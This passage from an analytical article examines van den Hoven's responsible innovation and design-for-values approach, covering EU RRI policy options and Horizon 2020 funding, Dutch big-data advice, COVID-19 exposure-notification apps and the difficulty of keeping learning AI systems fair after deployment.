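| 1. Business as usual | Keep the existing rules and leave countries to develop their own | Standards stay scattered and research money is wasted |
| 2. Improved business as usual | Apply RRI criteria in all EU research programmes, and fund research on RRI and work with stakeholders | It affects only the EU's own research money |
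| 3. Voluntary coordination | Work with member states on reporting, training, public purchasing, codes of conduct and standards | Effects are hard to estimate, and reporting is fairly expensive |
| 4. Binding law | Make RRI guidelines compulsory through regulations or directives | It is costly and inflexible, and may exceed the EU's powers |

It preferred the third option, with the second as a complement, mainly because of its reach. The EU planned to spend 79 billion euros on Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020, or about 11 billion a year. Governments, companies and universities in the EU had spent 245 billion on research and development in 2010, so conditions attached to EU grants would apply to only about a twentieth of the total. Public purchasing offered a way to influence companies, because public bodies' spending on goods and services came to more than 19% of the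 EU's gross domestic product.

A binding law would have reached everyone, and the group acknowledged that combining it with the second option would have the largest effect. The group advised against a law because countries were still trying out different approaches and would probably resist one. It could not quantify the benefits of any option.

Some of the group's evidence supports legal rules more strongly than its recommendation does. One of its success stories is Europe's developers of privacy-enhancing technology, who emerged in response to strict European privacy rules and are among the world leaders. The group said that neither the Commission's voluntary code for nanotechnology research, adopted in 2008, nor regulation in that field had yet helped to bring products to market. It had little evidence that voluntary coordination would work, though this may have been all that was politically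 possible in 2013.

### Conditions for being responsible

The group defined RRI in terms that closely follow van den Hoven's own 2013 chapter. The people who start an innovation or take part in it must be able, at an early stage,

- (A) to get relevant knowledge about the consequences of their actions and the options open to them,
- (B) to evaluate both in terms of moral values, and
- (C) to use the results as requirements for the design of new research, products and services.

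The group listed eleven values, from wellbeing to efficiency, that also appear in Van den Hoven's work. It called the resulting requirements "functional", whereas he would normally call them "non-functional", but the difference in wording matters little.

The group made two more important additions in its summary, where it extended the conditions to all stakeholders involved and put "societal needs" beside moral values. The first gives a say to people who do not build anything. The second allows aims that are not obviously moral, and the group expected RRI to make European industry more competitive. A designer could therefore sacrifice privacy to meet a societal need for growth and still claim to have followed (B).

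An annex to the group's report explains where the conditions come from. Strictly speaking, only people can be responsible, and an innovation cannot, just as a lazy chair is not itself lazy. People have an excuse if they had no real choice, did not know what they were doing or lacked the capacity for moral judgement. But some excuses are people's own fault. Someone who looks away from an accident cannot later plead that they did not know the victim was bleeding to death. The group concluded that people who accept responsibility for a project also have a higher-order responsibility to make sure they have the knowledge, options and moral capacity they will need.

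This is a second-order obligation, like the duty to innovate, but it is easier to accept because people can be obliged to find out what their options are even if none of them satisfies every value.

The group also partly answered the question of whose values designers should use. It required research and innovation to comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has a legal and democratic standing that a philosopher's list of values lacks. Human rights law had already supplied the values in the smart meter debate.

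### Judging the process or the product

Jack Stilgoe, another member of the group, was meanwhile developing a different approach with Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten. They published their framework in 2013, and a British research council, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, adopted it as policy a year later. Van den Hoven's group included an early version in its annex. On this approach, research and innovation should be

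- anticipatory, meaning that researchers think through different ways things could turn out,
- inclusive, meaning that they involve users, campaign groups and others,
- reflexive, meaning that they examine their own assumptions and how they have framed the problem, and
- responsive, meaning that they can change course when the work fails to match society's needs or meets ethical objections.

These are all features of how people work. Van den Hoven instead defines responsible innovation by its results, as something that widens the options for solving moral problems. The two approaches are often compatible, and the group used both, but they can lead to different judgments. Under this second definition, an engineer who consults nobody and invents a meter that protects privacy has innovated responsibly, although van den Hoven's conditions about knowledge and evaluation would still apply. If a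 team consults everyone but ends up with a worse meter, it has still done well on at least one of Stilgoe's dimensions.

Geoengineering, the deliberate manipulation of the earth's climate, shows what each approach can miss. The group called it a test case for responsible innovation. It would add an option for dealing with climate change, which counts in its favour on van den Hoven's definition. But many people, including scientists, worry that research on it will distract governments from cutting emissions, because the mere prospect of the option could weaken people's resolve. A count of feasible options will not include this effect. Researchers who follow the process approach would at least have to discuss it, and could decide to stop. But the four dimensions do not determine what they should decide, so they still need some view about which outcomes are acceptable. Van den Hoven's thresholds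 are meant to express such a view.

### Did the report bring in 500 million euros?

TU Delft states that the group's report was the basis for the Commission's decision to devote about 500 million euros of Horizon 2020 to RRI. That amount is roughly right, since the Commission set aside 462 million euros for Science with and for Society, the part of Horizon 2020 that covered RRI.

The claim about the report's role is harder to accept, because the Commission was already moving towards responsible research and innovation (RRI). It had funded a programme on science and society since 2002, under slightly different names. As Owen and colleagues recount, it held a workshop in May 2011 on what RRI should mean. That year it also proposed Horizon 2020, and René von Schomberg, a Commission official, circulated a definition of RRI. In April 2012 the research commissioner, Máire Geoghegan-Quinn, told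 a conference in Odense that RRI would be a cross-cutting concept in the new programme. The group's report appeared early in 2013. The EU adopted the Horizon 2020 regulation only that December, so the report could have helped to secure the money, but it came too late to put RRI on the agenda.

According to Owen and colleagues, the Commission then adopted the second of the four options, improved business as usual, which the group had recommended only as a complement to voluntary coordination. The four RRI projects that the Commission funded shortly before Horizon 2020 started from von Schomberg's definition of RRI rather than the group's. Von Schomberg describes RRI as a transparent process in which innovators and the rest of society respond to one another, and which should aim at products that are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable.

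Neither account is neutral, because von Schomberg co-wrote this history with two others and Delft was describing its own success. But the dates are not in dispute, and they suggest that van den Hoven supplied arguments and policy measures for something people in the Commission already wanted to do. His influence on MVI was probably greater, since Delft credits him with starting it, but Delft is not a neutral source here either.

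### The keys

In November 2014 delegates at a conference in Rome called on European institutions to build RRI into all their research programmes. In the Rome Declaration they defined RRI as aligning research and innovation with the values, needs and expectations of society. Delft regards the declaration as confirming its approach. A footnote, however, referred to six "keys": engagement, gender, ethics, science education, open access and governance.

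Geoghegan-Quinn had already mentioned the keys in Odense. Owen and colleagues explain that the keys came from the headings of the Commission's previous programme on science in society, and that keeping them let staff continue existing work. The Commission later dropped governance because it seemed too hard to put into practice. Researchers could understand the remaining five, officials could measure them, and some, such as the position of women in science, were important in their own right.

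But the five keys retained little of the idea of treating values as design requirements, and nothing in them corresponds to condition (C). A consortium developing a smart meter under the keys could employ as many women as men, publish in open-access journals, visit schools, pass an ethics review and hold a public meeting, and still build a meter that sends a household's readings to the supplier every quarter of an hour. The ethics key comes closest to van den Hoven's concern, but an ethics review can easily cover only how the researchers treat their test subjects, and not the product.

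The design approach survived in individual projects. In PRISMA, a Horizon 2020 project, Delft planned eight pilots with companies to bring RRI into industry. The Commission funded about 150 RRI projects by 2020, but several of those on information technology, much like NWO's top-ups, ran alongside the technical research instead of being part of it.

Carlos Moedas, research commissioner from the mid-2010s, turned the Commission's attention to open science, which means sharing data and results early and involving people outside universities. In Horizon Europe, the programme for 2021 to 2027, RRI remains as an aim to involve citizens and civil society organisations in setting research agendas. Reviewers now judge open science practices as part of a proposal's scientific excellence. Sharing data early may help outsiders notice a moral problem in time to fix it, but it does not oblige the researchers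 to change their design.

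## Later use on pandemic apps, big data and AI (2015 to 2026)

In 2015 van den Hoven, Pieter Vermaas and Ibo van de Poel published the *Handbook of Ethics, Values, and Technological Design*. It popularised a broader name, "design for values", which covers value sensitive design and similar methods developed in other fields. *An Integrative Review of Engineering Ethics Education at Delft University of Technology* (Phoenix, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists design for values as one of the three frameworks behind the ethics courses Delft teaches its engineers, along with responsible research and innovation and the ethics of risk.

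### Big data for Dutch companies

The Dutch minister of economic affairs wanted to know how companies could profit from big data without losing the public's trust in the internet. He set up an expert group, chaired by van den Hoven, which began work in the summer of 2015. Its members came from universities and business. Two represented the employers' federation, and none represented a consumer organisation.

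The Expertgroep Big data en privacy published its report, *Licht op de digitale schaduw*, in October 2016. In the preface, van den Hoven describes responsible innovation as a search for ways to enjoy the benefits of big data without losing privacy. He adds that our obligation to create such solutions grows with the interests at stake. His 2013 statement of the duty to innovate had not specified how much effort the duty demands. The preface gives at least a rough answer, although it leaves out how likely the effort is to succeed.

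Much of the group's advice concerned the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that would apply from May 2018. The regulation requires companies to protect personal data "by design and by default", so part of what van den Hoven had been asking of engineers was about to become a legal duty. Companies that breach this duty can be fined up to 10 million euros or 2% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

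The group wanted companies to do more than the minimum by assessing the risks whenever they used big data to target individuals, repeating the assessment regularly, and keeping the risks to customers separate from the company's own legal risks. It also wanted them to look for every point at which they could encrypt data or replace names with pseudonyms. It asked the government to give regulators enough staff to advise companies before they launched a service.

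Some of the technical solutions were not ready. For example, homomorphic encryption, which van den Hoven had recommended for smart meters, was good enough for trials but not for industrial use.

The group recommended allowing experiments in which companies could explore new services without having to predict them when they collected the data. This fits badly with van den Hoven's method, because a designer who does not know what the data are for cannot work out which data are necessary. That question had already caused problems for the smart meter.

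In the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2016), the minister welcomed the report and mostly promised further talks. He would talk to the data protection authority about the experiments and to other ministers about research into how AI affects individuals. He also planned a study of how data can entrench dominant companies. On staffing, he pointed to an inquiry that the authority and the justice ministry had already begun.

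That inquiry estimated the authority's annual staff costs under the new law at between 19.6 and 29.4 million euros, depending on its caseload. In July 2017 the authority used these figures to ask the negotiators of a new coalition government for money. Its letter, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Gegevensbescherming onder nieuwe EU-wetgeving* (2017), cites van den Hoven's group in a footnote as one of several sources on the economic promise of digital technology. The authority based its case for more staff on the new law, so the group probably had little to do with the request.

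The group also suggested a "regulatory sandbox", a British arrangement in which companies test new services in consultation with the regulator. The Dutch government has since planned one for AI, but it did so because EU law requires it.

### Health or privacy

The pandemic was a much harder test of the argument. In July 2020, when governments were trying out apps to trace infections, van den Hoven and his Delft colleagues Georgy Ishmaev and Matthew Dennis wrote *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic*. They objected to reasoning that runs roughly like this: we must give up either health or privacy, and we cannot give up health, so we must give up privacy.

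The conclusion follows only if the first premise is true. Ishmaev and colleagues call a dilemma false when that premise is wrong or nobody has produced evidence for it. They allow that some conflicts between health, privacy and the economy may be genuine, but they object that people accept such conflicts at face value when there is often an unexplored third option.

They also think that privacy can help public health, and that a government that sacrifices privacy for health may end up with less of both. A tracing app needs many users, and people who do not trust it will not install it. Some patients whose identities became known also suffered harassment, blackmail or physical attacks.

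Contact tracing means finding the people an infected person has recently met, so that they can take precautions. Health workers traditionally do this by interview, but an app can do it by recording which phones have been near each other. In a centralised system, the authorities or their contractors hold the records. Such a database attracts criminals, and the people who run it may misuse it.

Exposure notification avoids the database. A group of researchers proposed the idea under the name Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing, and Apple and Google built a similar system into their phones. It works in four steps:

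1. Each phone broadcasts random, temporary codes over Bluetooth.
2. Other phones nearby store the codes they receive.
3. When a user tests positive, the system publishes that user's codes on a server, without a name.
4. Any phone that has stored one of those codes warns its owner of a possible exposure.

The phones record no locations, and the health authority cannot find out who met whom unless users agree to tell it. In the values hierarchy, the value is privacy, the norm is that nobody else should learn whom you have met, and the design requirements are random codes and comparison on the phone.

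Norway, Lithuania and Germany abandoned centralised apps on privacy grounds. Britain's first app was meant to trace contacts, track the epidemic and assess symptoms. Britain abandoned it because of privacy problems, and because it worked poorly and had no clearly defined purpose. In Europe, exposure notification apps attracted notably more users.

This looks like a success for van den Hoven's option C, though it does not prove that privacy attracted users. Apple and Google supported exposure notification in their operating systems, and the apps had a narrower, clearer task. Any of these advantages could explain the difference.

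### What the third option left out

Governments had wanted tracing apps to warn people and to give researchers and health authorities data about how the virus was spreading. Exposure notification provides the warnings but little of the data, because nobody holds a central record to study.

The system therefore avoids the dilemma partly by dropping one of the original aims. In Kuran's model, this amounts to lowering the threshold for epidemiological knowledge until the new option meets it. That may well have been the right decision, but it is the kind of trade-off that a third option was supposed to make unnecessary. Ishmaev and his co-authors also list "either perfectly anonymous or useful for epidemiology" among the false dilemmas about data, but exposure notification does not show that this dilemma is false.

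A better example might be a proposal that the three discuss with approval, from the European research project SoBigData. It would give each user sole control of the data on their phone, let them share it by consent, and require its deletion after the pandemic. Researchers would then get data only from people who chose to share it, and those people may differ from everyone else.

The system did not fully protect privacy either. Shops that track customers by Bluetooth might be able to identify its users, and on Android phones Google could follow a user's location through the internet address and other identifiers. Apple and Google could also change the system with any software update. The design took power over personal data away from governments but let two companies dictate the terms of a public health measure. Ishmaev and colleagues worried that only those companies could make sure the system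 was dismantled afterwards.

### Did the apps reduce infections?

A tracing app can serve both health and privacy only if it improves health. In July 2020, Ishmaev and his co-authors had only weak evidence that such apps did. A systematic review by Isobel Braithwaite and colleagues had found little conclusive evidence that they worked. Some researchers thought that an app might slow the virus if 60% of the population used it, while others expected a limited effect even above that level. Nearly 40% of Icelanders used their country's app, the highest share anywhere at the time, but its impact was negligible. Early results from Switzerland, which used exposure notification, were more encouraging.

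The apps also had an engineering problem, because Bluetooth signal strength is a poor guide to distance. Signals bounce off surfaces and pass through some obstacles better than others. Researchers who tested the Apple and Google system in a tram raised doubts about whether it could tell which passengers had been close together, which it had to do to protect their health as well as their privacy.

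These findings come from the first months of the pandemic, before most exposure notification apps had been running for long, so they cannot show how many infections the apps prevented in later waves. The case does show that engineers could warn people about possible exposure without building a register of everyone's contacts, which many governments had at first treated as necessary for an app.

Van den Hoven's advice at the time was more cautious than the phrase "false dilemma" suggests. He was one of the experts the World Health Organization consulted for its guidance on tracing apps. In that guidance, the WHO warned that there were no established methods for measuring the apps' effectiveness, and called for rigorous review to ensure that the "trade-off of privacy is proportional to the public health impact achieved". If there is still a trade-off to weigh, good design has reduced the conflict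 between privacy and public health but not removed it, and someone still has to decide whether the remaining loss of privacy is justified.

### No silver bullets

Ishmaev and colleagues warn against treating an app as a "silver bullet". It cannot replace testing, protective equipment or tracing by health workers, and it depends on these measures, because nobody can report a positive result without a test. It may also give people a false sense of security. They recommend "comprehensive engineering", which means designing the technology together with the institutions, incentives and habits around it.

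The circumstances in which an app is used can also undo a value that engineers have built into it. A government may promise that an app is voluntary, but if employers or universities demand it, people have little choice. Some American companies seemed to be moving that way with their own tracing tools. Authorities may also find new uses for the data, or keep emergency powers after the emergency. Engineers can make some of this harder by collecting less data, but a legislature has to pass any rule against compulsory use. Van den Hoven's broad notion of design would include that rule, but making it is still a task for different people with different powers, as it was with the smart meter.

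Immunity certificates are a harder case for the duty to innovate. They were meant to let people who had recovered from the virus prove it and return to normal life. In mid-2020 nobody knew whether infection gave lasting immunity, and the antibody tests were unreliable. Better science could fix both problems, and better cryptography could let people show a certificate while revealing almost nothing else. But even a certificate that worked perfectly would divide people into those who may go to work and those who may not, and would give the second group a reason to catch the disease. Better data handling would not remove this discrimination, because it comes from the certificate's purpose.

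### AI that changes after the design is finished

The 2020 article was also sceptical about AI. It described systems that help doctors read lung scans as promising, provided that medical researchers helped build them. It expressed serious doubts about diagnosing the virus from the sound of a patient's voice. It found little room for any ethical justification where authorities used opaque algorithms to judge people using data collected without consent. This usefully limits van den Hoven's position, since it means that the responsible choice is sometimes not to deploy the system.

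Since then he has worked on AI largely as an adviser and organiser. He directs the Delft Digital Ethics Centre, which TU Delft launched in May 2022 to study questions such as fairness in AI with government agencies and companies. In 2023 he joined a committee that advises the Dutch tax, customs and benefits services on risk models and algorithms. Later that year, according to TU Delft, he told a round table at the European Parliament that responsible innovation was a productive way to address the ethical problems of generative AI. He also belongs to expert groups on ethics at the European Commission and the World Health Organization, according to HCSS, a research institute in The Hague. These posts put him in contact with people who buy and regulate AI, but they are not evidence that any system became fairer as a result.

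His main recent statement on AI is *Ethics of AI*, a chapter written with Buijsman and Klenk for a Cambridge handbook published in 2025. They argue that AI raises familiar problems of fairness, responsibility and privacy in a new form, because people can only partly steer and predict what the systems produce. They consider lists of values a good start, but because such lists often fail to settle what to do in a particular setting, they point to "mid-level" theories, which already address a specific range of moral questions and indicate which facts to find out. Their examples include Rawls's theory of justice, Philip Pettit's account of freedom as the absence of domination, and Richard Posner's economic theory of law.

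This partly answers Manders-Huits's complaint that value sensitive design has no ethical theory for settling trade-offs, since designers now have several to choose from. But a follower of Rawls would ask how a system for detecting benefit fraud treats the worst-off, while a follower of Posner would compare its costs with the money it saves. They could easily recommend different systems, and the designer would need some further reason to prefer one theory.

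Machine learning also makes the method harder to apply in practice. An engineer can check a smart meter's specification to confirm that it sends a reading every two months, but no line in the specification of a system that learns from data makes it fair. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, conclude that value sensitive design needs some modification for AI. People may not understand how a system has learned certain things, so designers have to pay special attention to transparency, explicability and accountability. The criticism carries some weight because van de Poel helped to develop the Delft approach.

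Suppose a hospital wants a fair system for reading lung scans and requires that it miss no more than 5% of infections among either men or women. In tests before release, the system misses 4% among men and 5% among women, so it passes. A year later, after further training on new scans, it misses 1% among men and 7% among women. If the two groups are the same size, the average miss rate has fallen from 4.5% to 4%. But the system no longer meets the requirement, even though nobody changed the requirement or decided to care less about women.

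The natural remedy is to keep testing whether the system meets the requirement throughout its life. Van den Hoven can easily accept this, because he has always wanted designers to see how values work out in practice and adjust. But it does change what the method requires. Early attention to values was supposed to spare people expensive corrections later, whereas a hospital with a learning system has to keep paying for tests and be prepared to switch the system off. Continued testing also cannot show whether 5% was the right limit, or whether it will still seem acceptable in ten years.

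Running the tests also has to be in somebody's interest. In 2016 the Expertgroep Big data en privacy argued that responsible companies had the best chance of keeping their customers' trust, and so could gain a competitive advantage. The group admitted that the temptation of short-term profit was strong, and that companies feel less need to behave responsibly the further they are from consumers. For example, a firm that buys and analyses data for other firms may have no contact with the people the data describes.

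By 2020 van den Hoven and his co-authors were writing about companies whose commercial interests directly contradict human rights because they make their money from surveillance. Such a company has no reason to adopt design for values voluntarily, since following those values would put it out of business. The pressure has to come from outside, for instance from a regulator that can fine the company and has enough staff to check compliance.
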